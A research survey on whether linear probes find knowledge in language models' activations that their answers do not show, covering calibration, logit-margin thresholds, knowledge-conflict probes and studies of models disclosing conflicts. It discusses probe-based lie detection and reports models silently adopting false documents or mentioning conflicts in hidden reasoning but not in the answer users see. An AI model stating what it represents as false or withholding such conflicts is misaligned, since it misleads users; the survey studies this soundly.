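Probes are often slightly more accurate than the models they read. Some researchers took this as a sign that models state things they know to be false, and *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) tested that interpretation. In a talk on the paper, Casper gave the example of a model that answers about 70% of questions correctly while a probe gets 75%. The same gap would appear if the probe were right on 15 questions in a hundred where the model is wrong, and wrong on 10 where the model is right, so it doesn't show that the model knows the truth on 5% of questions and says something else. The probe could also be close to guessing on all the questions where the two disagree.

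### Confabulation, deception and heterogeneity

Liu and colleagues got answers from the same model in two ways. They ranked the possible answers by the model's output probabilities, and they trained a linear probe to classify question-answer pairs as correct or incorrect. In their example, a model asked "Is Sting a police officer?" gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, while the probe gives "yes" a 0.1 chance of being correct. They sorted such disagreements into three kinds.

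| Kind | Probe | Model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | Unsure | Confidently wrong |
| "Deception" | Confidently right | Confidently wrong |
| Heterogeneity | More reliable on some questions | More reliable on others |

The category's name is in quotation marks in the original because it implies nothing about the model's intentions. A model that believed one answer and chose to state another would produce such cases, but the cases do not prove that it did so.

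When a model confabulates, a probe can be more accurate than the model's answers even if it finds no firm knowledge. Suppose a model answers "yes" with 90% confidence to 100 questions and is right on 45. A probe that gives "no" a probability of 0.55 on every question will get 55 right, ten more than the model, though it is barely better than a coin toss on each question. The probe does better because it is calibrated, meaning that the answers it gives a 55% chance are right about 55% of the time.

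Liu and colleagues found that calibration explained much of the probes' advantage. On GPT-J, the probe's accuracy was 62.5% to the model's 61.8% on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions from web searches), 88.6% to 84.1% on SciQ (science exam questions) and 71.0% to 50.4% on CREAK (true and false assertions). On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse, and the two rarely contradicted each other confidently. Only CREAK had many of these confident contradictions, which Liu and colleagues call "deception", but the probe also made many errors there and the model's answers were at chance. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt for each experiment and suspect that a better one would have changed the results, especially on CREAK.

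Two further results suggest that the probe does not recover everything the model knows. A weighted average of the two methods reached 90.5% on SciQ, so the output contained information that the probe had missed. The comparison was also uneven, because the probe learned from labelled examples and the model did not. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, although the probe stayed 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ.

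These models are old, but the calibration effect also appears in a recent one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy for a forecasting model. The gap was 0.044 for a probe and 0.093 for the probability the model wrote in its answer.

### Scoring candidate answers from inside and outside

Later studies made a stronger case for hidden knowledge. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in freely written answers and found that the signal is strongest at the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, a probe on the answer token had an AUROC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B Instruct, compared with 0.71 at the last token. The best output-based score, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens,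 reached 0.75. The gap was smaller for Llama 3 8B Instruct, at 0.83 to 0.79. Probes trained on one task rarely beat the logits on another, except where the tasks needed similar skills.

An error detector may detect only that the model is uncertain, not which answer is right. Orgad and colleagues therefore sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose among them. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points in some groups of questions that the model usually answered wrongly or inconsistently, but it rose little where the model was mostly right. The large gains are partly due to how the researchers formed the groups, since a model's default answer will do badly on questions selected because the model usually gets them wrong.

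Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turned the idea into a definition. For each question they collected correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and measured knowledge as

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a correct and a wrong answer

K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

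They tried three external scores: the probability that the model writes the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score came from a linear probe, trained mostly on questions the model had answered correctly so that it would learn to separate answers the model could plausibly tell apart. The test had about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

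One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Candidate | Correct? | Output probability | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
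| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranks every pair correctly, so K is 1. But it gives "Volvo" only an 8% chance of being correct, and at a threshold of 0.5 it would reject all six answers. K measures whether a score puts answers in the right order, which is a weaker test than whether it identifies the true ones.

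Across three models, the internal K was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best external K, with a difference of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but when a correct answer was added to the candidates, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. A probe that had only learned to prefer likely answers could not have done this.

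This is good evidence that activations can contain a better ranking than the usual output scores. It is weaker evidence that no external score could match the probe, since Gekhman and colleagues tried three external scores and trained none of them. The practical benefit was modest. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. Choosing from the 1,000 samples by output probability raised this to 22.3%, and choosing by probe raised it to 23.7%.

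### A good ranking behind a bad threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* how much of such a gap requires access to activations. They used 600 logical arguments, built from 30 patterns of deduction in 20 subject areas. Each argument appeared once with its true conclusion and once with a conclusion made invalid by a single edit, such as reversing its meaning or swapping two names. The model had to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES all 1,200 times, so its accuracy was 50%.

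A linear probe on layer 18 distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, tested each time on a pattern of deduction held out of training. A probe on activations from conclusions without their premises still reached 0.817, so part of the signal came from how plausible the conclusion sounded. But on conclusions edited only by swapping roles within a sentence, the probe without premises fell to 0.592, while the probe with premises reached 0.915. The model had therefore used the premises to judge the conclusion.

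The output also contained much of this information. The logit margin between YES and NO, which takes no training to compute, ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. The model still answered YES every time because all 1,200 margins were positive, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above zero.

Six invented margins show how a threshold can hide a good ranking.

| Conclusion valid? | Margin (YES minus NO) | Answer at threshold 0 | Answer at threshold 2.4 |
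|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 3.4 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 3.1 | YES | YES |
| No | 2.8 | YES | YES |
| Yes | 2.6 | YES | YES |
| No | 2.1 | YES | NO |
| No | 1.7 | YES | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine pairs of one valid and one invalid conclusion, an AUROC of 0.89. The average margin is 2.6, about 4.5 standard deviations above zero, so the model answers YES to all six conclusions and gets three right. Moving the threshold from zero to 2.4 would classify five of the six correctly.

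Villuri and colleagues state the general point as a proposition. When a model must choose between YES and NO, its answer depends on one number:

m = u·h

answer = YES if m > 0, otherwise NO

Here h is the final vector in the residual stream, and u is the difference between the output matrix's weights for YES and for NO. Going from h to the margin m and then to the answer can lose information about validity but cannot add any. The answer is informative only if the direction u separates valid from invalid conclusions and some margins are positive while others are negative.

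If a model's answers are no better than chance, comparing the margin with a probe can therefore separate three explanations.

| Explanation | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of a probe | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Move the threshold |
| Concealed | About 0.5 | High | Use the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | None, since there is no verdict to recover |

The 0.6B model is mainly miscalibrated. To test this, Villuri and colleagues held out each of 30 patterns of deduction in turn, fitted a single threshold on the other 29, and applied it to the one held out. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well, but only because half the conclusions were valid. Someone monitoring a model would rarely know that share in advance. The threshold also transferred only partly to other wordings of the question.

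Four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. They moved the average margin from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, mostly kept the margins in the same order, and raised accuracy to 81.4%. Letting the model reason before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. Moving the threshold could not have raised it that far, so the reasoning probably added new computation.

The threshold explanation also held across models. In 90 combinations of model, question wording, answer words and option order, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The explanation failed when the answers were arbitrary letters. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The model had computed the verdict but attached it to the wrong letter, which changing the threshold can't correct.

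In larger models the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

| Measure | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of free answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

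The 8B model gave worse free answers than the 4B model because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. The probe did much better than these free answers but only 0.008 better than the margin, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. Comparing the probe only with the free answers might therefore lead someone to call the large gap hidden knowledge. A probe may still be useful in individual cases, since one gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 conclusions that the 4B model had misjudged.

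Villuri and colleagues also checked that their method does not find hidden knowledge in every task. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked the model whether the ant ended at a given position. Every false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not indicate the answer, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500. The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, so there was almost nothing to recover. For paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704.

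Villuri and colleagues mainly conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, but the short paths fit this less well than the logic task. The margin captured 83% of the probe's lead over chance on the logic task (0.387 of 0.464) but only 43% on the short paths (0.087 of 0.204). The model was partly able to solve the short-path problems, and its activations held much more information about them than its output did. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer and both tasks were artificial, so it is unclear which pattern is more common in ordinary use.

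### How the choice of baseline affects the gap

A probe's lead over the model also depends on how researchers score the model's own answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took 50 questions and averaged the difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers. They then scored new answers by how far their activations pointed in this direction. Qwen 2.5 7B went from 48% to 80% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and from 40% to 81% on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. They concluded that the activations contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses.

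The baseline scored each answer by its length-adjusted probability given the question. A model may do much better when it sees all the options and picks one.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, found that Qwen 2.5 7B answers 90.9% of ARC-Challenge questions correctly in multiple-choice form, with three options instead of the usual four, and that their probe did not improve on this. The two tests are not identical, but 90.9% is higher than the 80% that Armstrong and colleagues reached with their direction, so a weak baseline may account for much of the gain.

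TruthfulQA remains an exception. Park and colleagues' probe beat Qwen there by 21 points and Llama 3.1 8B by 20. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), P(True) scored 0.48 on TruthfulQA and an activation-based method scored 0.93, while both scored above 0.9 on three ordinary question sets. But the models may not be withholding knowledge. *The Confidence Manifold* points out that models assert TruthfulQA's misconceptions confidently, and that their output then reflects what they believe. If so, a probe that picks the true answer matches the dataset's label, not the model's belief.

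Park and colleagues also found large gaps on BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer to about half the questions is that the text does not say. Llama 3.1 8B chose this option in 13 to 27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38 to 51%. A constant bias against this option would produce the same pattern, as a constant bias did with the YES and NO answers in Villuri and colleagues' study. Park and colleagues reduced the gap by editing the activations so that the model's choice followed the probe, but this does not show that using the activations was necessary to reduce it.

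### What a claim of hidden knowledge has to rule out

A probe should first have to outperform the best available measure based on the model's output. This baseline should use at least the logit margin with a fitted threshold, because the written answer discards most of the information in the margin. The same control matters in lie detection, where the self-report logit (the margin between admitting and denying a lie) can perform as well as probes.

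Several positive results compare activations only with the model's text, which is an easier test than comparing them with its output probabilities. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model on activations, trained on a few dozen examples, often estimated economic statistics better than the numbers the language model wrote. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) found that activations reflect when a calculation is running on corrupted input, even if the model's stated confidence does not. Both show that activations contain information missing from the text, but the output probabilities might have contained it too.

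Probes have a mixed record against output probabilities. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), output confidence detected errors better than probes did in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only about 0.66, no better than three measures of confidence combined. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) looked only at questions where models were most confident, because output checks miss confident mistakes. There, probes beat the models' own confidence in all fifteen models on the simple true and false statements collected by Marks and Tegmark, but added little on datasets where confident answers were usually right.

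Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, set the most demanding baseline. They trained a predictor on information available without activations, including the answer's text, its length, its token probabilities, its agreement with repeated samples and the prompt, then measured how much adding activations improved it. When models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, AUROC rose by 0.002 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions it rose by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama, though Llama's gain shrank to 0.039 once the baseline also included the full response. The gains on the identifier task were tiny partly because there was little room for improvement, as a predictor given only the identifier Qwen had written already reached an AUROC of 0.983.

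The visible text can also reveal an error. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. Ten simple features of the text, such as length and completeness, did at least as well as probes, because the models mostly failed by writing fragments. Accurate labels matter too. Keyword matching marked 15.7% of the conclusions as correct, but only 5.5% passed a careful check. The keyword labels partly measured the form of the answer, so any probe that detected form appeared to detect correctness. Exact labels, like those in the logic and grid tasks, avoid this problem.

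A probe may also succeed by recognising hard questions. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested this on a model that runs its layers several times for each token. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before any answer appeared, a probe predicted success on logic problems with an AUROC of 0.758, while token confidence scored 0.515. On a second set of problems, token confidence and simple facts about the question predicted success about as well as the probe. Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. The probe still scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time, though on only 73 pairs. A language model trained to read the same tokens did about as well, so the text largely contained this signal too.

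There is little reason to expect every model to represent whether its answers are correct. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) notes that correctness depends on the world as well as the answer, so a model need not represent it. In that study, activations improved the prediction of correctness by at most about 3 percentage points over features of the prompt. But a model must compute somewhere whether to answer or decline, because it makes that decision itself.

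### The abstention gap

A model can also fail to act on information about the question itself. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, tested this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 3,369 questions. Of these, 1,031 had no knowable answer, for example because they were subjective, hypothetical or about the future. By layer 15, a linear probe separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, but the model declined to answer only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones.

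The post interprets this as the model knowing that a question has no answer and answering anyway. But the model also declined 641 of the answerable questions, about 27%, which is a slightly higher rate than for the unanswerable ones. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, because a quiz question can have an answer that an 8B model never learned. Among the unanswerable questions, the ones the model answered got higher unanswerability scores from the probe, on average, than the ones it declined. The property that the probe detected therefore does not fully explain why the model declined.

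The gap between 97.4% and 24.4% is also hard to interpret without the controls that Villuri and colleagues used. The answerable questions came from existing quiz sets, while the dataset's creators wrote the others to be unanswerable, so a classifier that saw only the wording might also separate them well. The post suggests that the probe may be detecting something like plausibility. It does not measure the logit margin between answering and declining. If that margin separated the two kinds of question well, the model would merely be answering too often, and a different threshold could correct this. If it did not, the activations would contain information that the output does not express.

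## Probes that tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory

In knowledge-conflict experiments, researchers record what a model answers from memory, add a contradicting statement to the prompt, and see which of the two answers the model gives. They then train a probe using labels based on the model's answers, rather than on the facts as for a truth probe. The probe learns to tell where an answer came from, whether or not the answer is true.

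### The knowledge-conflict experiment

In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment in five steps on four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters.

1. Ask without context. The model completes a sentence such as "OneDrive is owned by".
2. Record the remembered answer. Mistral 7B writes "Microsoft". A wrong answer would also count, because the aim is to find out what the model remembers.
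3. Choose a contradicting answer of the same type, from among those the model considers least likely. This makes it improbable that the model learned it in training. Here the choice is "Toyota".
4. Insert it and ask again. The prompt now reads "OneDrive is owned by Toyota. OneDrive is owned by".
5. Label the reply by the source it matches.

| Inserted statement | Remembered answer | New reply | Label |
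|---|---|---|---|
| OneDrive is owned by Toyota | Microsoft | Microsoft | Memory |
| The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is headquartered in Lyon | Atlanta | Lyon | Prompt |
| Lisa Appignanesi has citizenship of Finland | the UK | France | Neither (discarded) |

The models' answers mostly matched the inserted statement. Tighidet and colleagues discarded many of these cases to get equal numbers of both labels, which left about 2,000 prompts per model. They then trained linear probes on the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks at several tokens. To check that a probe had not just learned about one kind of fact, they sorted the facts into eight groups, such as geography and religion, and tested each probe on a group left out of its training data.

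Probes predicted the source best at the end of the relation in the question ("owned by"), just before the answer. A probe there, on layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, was 87% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on the inserted answer itself, which comes before the question, also predicted the source, but less accurately. Control probes on the first token of the prompt scored about 50%, as expected, because that token comes before the contradiction, so the contradiction cannot affect its activations.

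The control does not rule out that a probe could predict the source partly from how familiar the subject is. Tighidet and colleagues found that models were more likely to keep a remembered answer when its subject was common in training text. The first token often covers only part of the subject's name ("Lisa" in "Lisa Appignanesi"), so a probe there would miss this familiarity and score 50% anyway. The results also depended on which prompts the researchers kept when balancing the labels, and in some cases accuracy had a standard deviation of 11 points across random selections.

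### Registering a conflict and choosing a source

A model could register that its prompt contradicts its memory well before it settles on an answer, so *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* trained separate probes for the conflict and the choice of source. For the first probe, the researchers gave Llama 3 8B each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted its remembered answer. The probe used the residual stream at the final position, before the model had written anything, to classify which kind of passage the prompt contained. For the second, they used only prompts with contradicting passages and trained the probe to predict whether the reply would match the passage or the model's memory.

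The conflict probe performed at chance in the early layers, began to work around layer 8, and peaked at 90% accuracy in layers 13 and 14. The source probe peaked later, at layer 16 or 17. The researchers conclude that the model detects the conflict before deciding which source to use. That order is plausible, but a probe peaks where the information is easiest to read, which may not be where the model uses it. A follow-up paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), also found the conflict signal in the middle layers and a weaker one in later layers.

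It is less certain that the conflict probe detects a conflict, because its label only records which passage was in the prompt. The 90% figure comes from NQSwap, a dataset whose contradicting passages replace the name of the right answer with another name. The rest of the passage still fits the original name, so a probe might detect that the text is odd without comparing it with the model's memory.

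Models seem to respond to such clues. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, uses them to explain two seemingly contradictory results. Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, and models ignored the passage about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues used fluently written false passages, and models accepted them about 96% of the time.

The conflict probe could be detecting whether the passage is false rather than whether it contradicts the model's memory. When the model remembers the right answer, any passage that contradicts it is false, so the two labels are the same. Testing the probe on questions where the model is wrong and the passage is right would distinguish the two. For example, if a model remembers Sydney as Australia's capital and the passage names Canberra, a conflict probe should flag the passage and a truth probe should not.

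### Leaving the model only one source

Boer, Brink and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that conflict experiments mix up where an answer came from with how the model resolved a contradiction. Their dataset, AttriWiki, makes only one source available at a time. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply each name without seeing it, using a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage itself, cut off just before the name. They counted a name as known if the model supplied it in any of the three tests.

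If a model knew that Henry III was king of England at the Battle of Evesham, Boer and colleagues would remove every mention of him from the passage on the battle and add an unfinished sentence that calls for his name, so the model had to recall it. If the model did not know the name, they would leave it in the passage for the model to read and remove a different name, so that signs of editing would not reveal whether the answer came from the passage or from memory. This gave 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

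The probes' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes. A class's F1 score combines recall with precision (the share of cases assigned to the class that belong there). The best probes reached 0.96 when they read the last token of the name as the model wrote it. Linear probes that read the first token of the answer reached 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers that saw only the text scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording partly predicted the label, but the activations predicted it much better.

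Without retraining, the probes were also 94% to almost 100% accurate on two other question sets. This is weaker evidence than the accuracy suggests, because each set had only one correct label. It was always "memory" for WebQuestions, whose prompts had no passage, and always "prompt" for SQuAD, whose prompts all had a passage containing the answer. A classifier that only checked whether the prompt included a passage would have scored 100% on both.

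Boer and colleagues tested for shortcuts of this kind in three ways.

| Test | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | A question the model can answer from memory, with an unrelated passage | The probe reported "memory" in 92% of cases |
| Both sources | A question the model can answer from memory, with a passage that also answers it | The probe reported "prompt" in 87% of cases |
| Decoy | An unrelated passage that happens to contain the correct answer | Accuracy was 72% for a linear probe and 54% for a small neural network |

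The irrelevant passages show that the probe detects more than the presence of a passage, and the questions with both sources show that it detects more than whether the model knows the fact. But a probe that only checked whether the answer appears anywhere in the prompt would pass both tests. Only the decoys test for that shortcut, and on them the linear probe did much worse than before and the neural network was close to guessing. Some of the apparent mistakes may be correct readings, because the model may have copied the right name from the unrelated passage.

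Knowing an answer's source helps predict whether the answer is wrong. When the model had the fact in memory and the passage was irrelevant, errors were up to about 70% more common if the probe classified the source as the prompt. When the model needed the passage, errors were about 30% more common if the probe classified the source as memory. An error rate of 20% would rise to 34% in the first situation and 26% in the second. Boer and colleagues give the example of an Air Canada chatbot that told a customer about a refund rule that did not exist, for which a tribunal held the airline liable. A source probe might have shown that the answer did not come from the airline's policy. Answers still need to be checked, because many errors remained even when the model used the right source.

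### From questions to computer code

A source probe would be more useful if it worked on tasks unlike those in its training data. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025), in *That's Deprecated!*, tested this with programming. They had three Llama 3 models write short Python programs and noted which functions each program used. They then told the model that Python no longer had one of those functions and asked again. They labelled the new program as coming from memory if it still used the function and from the prompt if it didn't. They also ran a conventional conflict experiment with questions about capitals and Olympic champions.

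How well a model knew a fact strongly affected whether it accepted a false version of it. The 8B model accepted a plainly stated false capital in 0.5% of cases but a false Olympic champion in 77%. It kept using the supposedly removed function in 83% of its programs.

Probes trained and tested on the same kind of task were almost perfect in the later layers. When Bae and colleagues trained them on the questions and tested them on code, the best probe reached 80.65% accuracy, at layer 20 of the 8B model. Accuracy at most other layers was close to 50%, and at layer 23 of the 3B model it was 28%, so that probe was usually wrong. The researchers conclude that models mainly encode the distinction differently in each domain, and that a more general encoding begins to appear in larger models.

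These probes may not detect the source of an answer. Bae and colleagues describe them that way, but they list their probing data as "conflict" and "true" statements, which suggests that the label records whether the prompt contained a contradiction. The 8B model's replies also suggest this, because it accepted so few false capitals that a source probe would have had almost no false-capital examples labeled "prompt". About two-thirds of the statements in the question data were conflicts, so calling everything a conflict would give about 67% accuracy, which is what the probes scored in the earliest layers.

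The probes may also have failed less completely on code than their accuracy suggests. At many layers of the 8B model, average accuracy was exactly 50.00%, which is what a probe would score if it gave every example the same label, since half of the code examples were conflicts. These probes may still rank conflicts apart from other examples better than chance but have a badly placed threshold, like the model that always answered YES in Villuri and colleagues' logic task. Measuring AUROC would show whether they do.

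### What the source of an answer leaves open

Even a perfect source probe would not show that a model privately disagrees with its answer. An example is a false document that Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) wrote for an experiment in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*. It describes a patient with a stab wound to the chest, in shock and with inaudible heart sounds. The document recommends draining the space around the lungs, but the correct next step is to drain the fluid around the heart.

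Suppose a user asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, and the model writes, "The article recommends draining the space around the lungs." The answer came from the prompt, and the summary is accurate and honest even if the model represents the advice as wrong. The table compares this case with four others, assuming both probes work perfectly.

| What the model does | Source probe | Conflict probe | Is the reply honest? |
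|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the article accurately | Prompt | Conflict | Yes |
| Never learned the right treatment and repeats the article's advice | Prompt | No conflict | Yes |
| Remembers the right treatment, but the article changes its mind | Prompt | Conflict | Yes, though mistaken |
| Still believes the remembered treatment is right, but gives the article's advice as its own | Prompt | Conflict | No |
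| Comes to believe the article, but gives the remembered treatment as its own advice | Memory | Conflict | No |

The source probe gives the same reading for three honest replies and a dishonest one. In the last row, its reading is "memory" for a reply that is dishonest even though the treatment is correct. The conflict probe comes closer to detecting private disagreement because it distinguishes a model with a competing answer from one without. But it gives the same reading whether the model summarises the article, sincerely changes its mind or hides what it thinks. Telling these cases apart would also require information about what the user asked for and which answer the model now accepts, which is why it helps to combine source and truth readings.

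Experiments can partly test whether a model retains its remembered answer when it gives the document's answer. Jeripity Venkata gave five models 100 questions, each with one false sentence, and changed only the instruction. When told to use only the document, every model gave the false answer every time. When told to use its own knowledge, with the same sentence still in the prompt, GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 6% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8%, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 12%, Llama 4 Maverick in 51% and DeepSeek V3 in 71%. In at least the first three models, following the document had rarely replaced the remembered answer.

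This does not show that the remembered answer was active while the model was following the document, because the new instruction may have caused the model to retrieve it. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* provides more direct evidence by tracing both kinds of knowledge through a model's layers. According to Boer and colleagues, it found that the two coexist as overlapping signals, and that the one that builds up more strength determines the answer. If so, a probe could still find the losing answer.

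A convincing passage may have a deeper effect than a single sentence. In *Task Matters*, GPT-5.2 answered multiple-choice questions under instructions to rely on its own knowledge. It gave its original answer 89.2% of the time when the accompanying passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. The plausible passages may have changed what the model believed, which could be reasonable because the researchers took them from datasets whose questions have more than one acceptable answer. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, conflicts made little difference. Models can therefore report a claim accurately even when it contradicts what they remember, as in the summary of the medical article.

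### How often models disclose a conflict

A model that follows a document can still tell the user that the document contradicts the answer it would give from memory. Luo and colleagues measured how often five recent models do this. They took difficult questions in psychology, economics and health, and questions from two existing conflict datasets, and kept only those that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For the questions in the three subjects, another language model wrote documents defending a wrong answer. Each model then received a question with its false document, wrote a two-to-four-sentence justification, and chose an answer. A judge model checked the justification and the reasoning before it for an explicit statement of the conflict.

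Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses mentioned it. On all but one dataset, the models usually chose the document's answer. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged those least. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts more often than the other models.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in the justification the user would see. Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite. A model that leaves the conflict out of its justification may have considered it and decided that the document was right, so the omission is not always a lie. But the user still gets no warning from the justification, and chat interfaces often hide the reasoning.

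In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was silent adoption, Luo and colleagues' term for when a model follows the document without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, which they saw most in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the conflict but still gives the document's answer.

They then tried more realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol with the chest-wound document. The models also rated each document's plausibility from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (agrees with established knowledge). They flagged nearly all the conflicts in the least plausible documents but only about a quarter in the most plausible ones. A model that rates a false document 3 has judged it correct, so it may not flag the conflict because it did not detect the error. This explanation does not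 always hold, since models sometimes rated a document fully plausible and then objected when asked to act on it. They also occasionally reported a conflict in documents written to support the correct answer.

These rates were measured on documents made to contradict a model. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that such conflicts are rare in evidence retrieved to check real claims, and that synthetic datasets exaggerate how often models reject what they read. Conflicts are much more common in some other settings, such as the news questions on which most of Llama2-7B's remembered answers disagreed with the document. The rate of silent adoption on constructed conflicts therefore cannot predict how often users will encounter a conflict.

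Luo and colleagues describe silent adoption as a failure to register the conflict, but they had only the models' text as evidence. A model could represent the contradiction in its activations without mentioning it in its reasoning or answer. Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro have public weights, so researchers could run a conflict probe on these models' silent cases to find out how many contain a conflict signal.

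## Attention heads that carry the prompt's answer and the remembered answer

A conflict probe can detect a contradiction in a model's activations, but it cannot show which parts of the model produced the answer. To find those parts, researchers measure how much each attention head adds to the remembered answer and to the prompt's answer, then switch heads off and see whether the output changes. Most of this work uses questions with one-word answers. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, for example, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) gave models the false statement "The capital of France is Rome" and asked for the capital of France.

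### What one head adds to each answer

The method for measuring a head's contribution is called logit attribution, and it relies on the fact that every component adds to the residual stream. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, applied it to all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B. Leaving out a rescaling step, a head at the final position computes

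z = a₁·V·x₁ + a₂·V·x₂ + …

o = O·z

contribution to a token's logit = u·o

Here x₁ and x₂ are the vectors at the positions the head can read, and a₁ and a₂ are its attention weights, which sum to 1. V and O are learned matrices, o is what the head adds to the stream, and u is the output matrix's weights for the token being scored. If o is (2, −1), and u is (1, −1) for "Paris" and (0.5, 1) for "Rome", the head adds 3.0 to the score for "Paris" and nothing to the score for "Rome".

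In an invented case where all other components treat the two cities equally, the contributions might look like this.

| Heads | Read mainly from | Add to "Paris" | Add to "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory heads | "France" | 3.0 | 0 |
| Context heads | "Rome" | 0 | 4.2 |
| Total | | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The model answers "Rome", which is about 3.3 times as likely as "Paris". A researcher can measure the 3.0 for "Paris" even though it doesn't show in the answer. Without the context heads, "Paris" would lead by 3.0.

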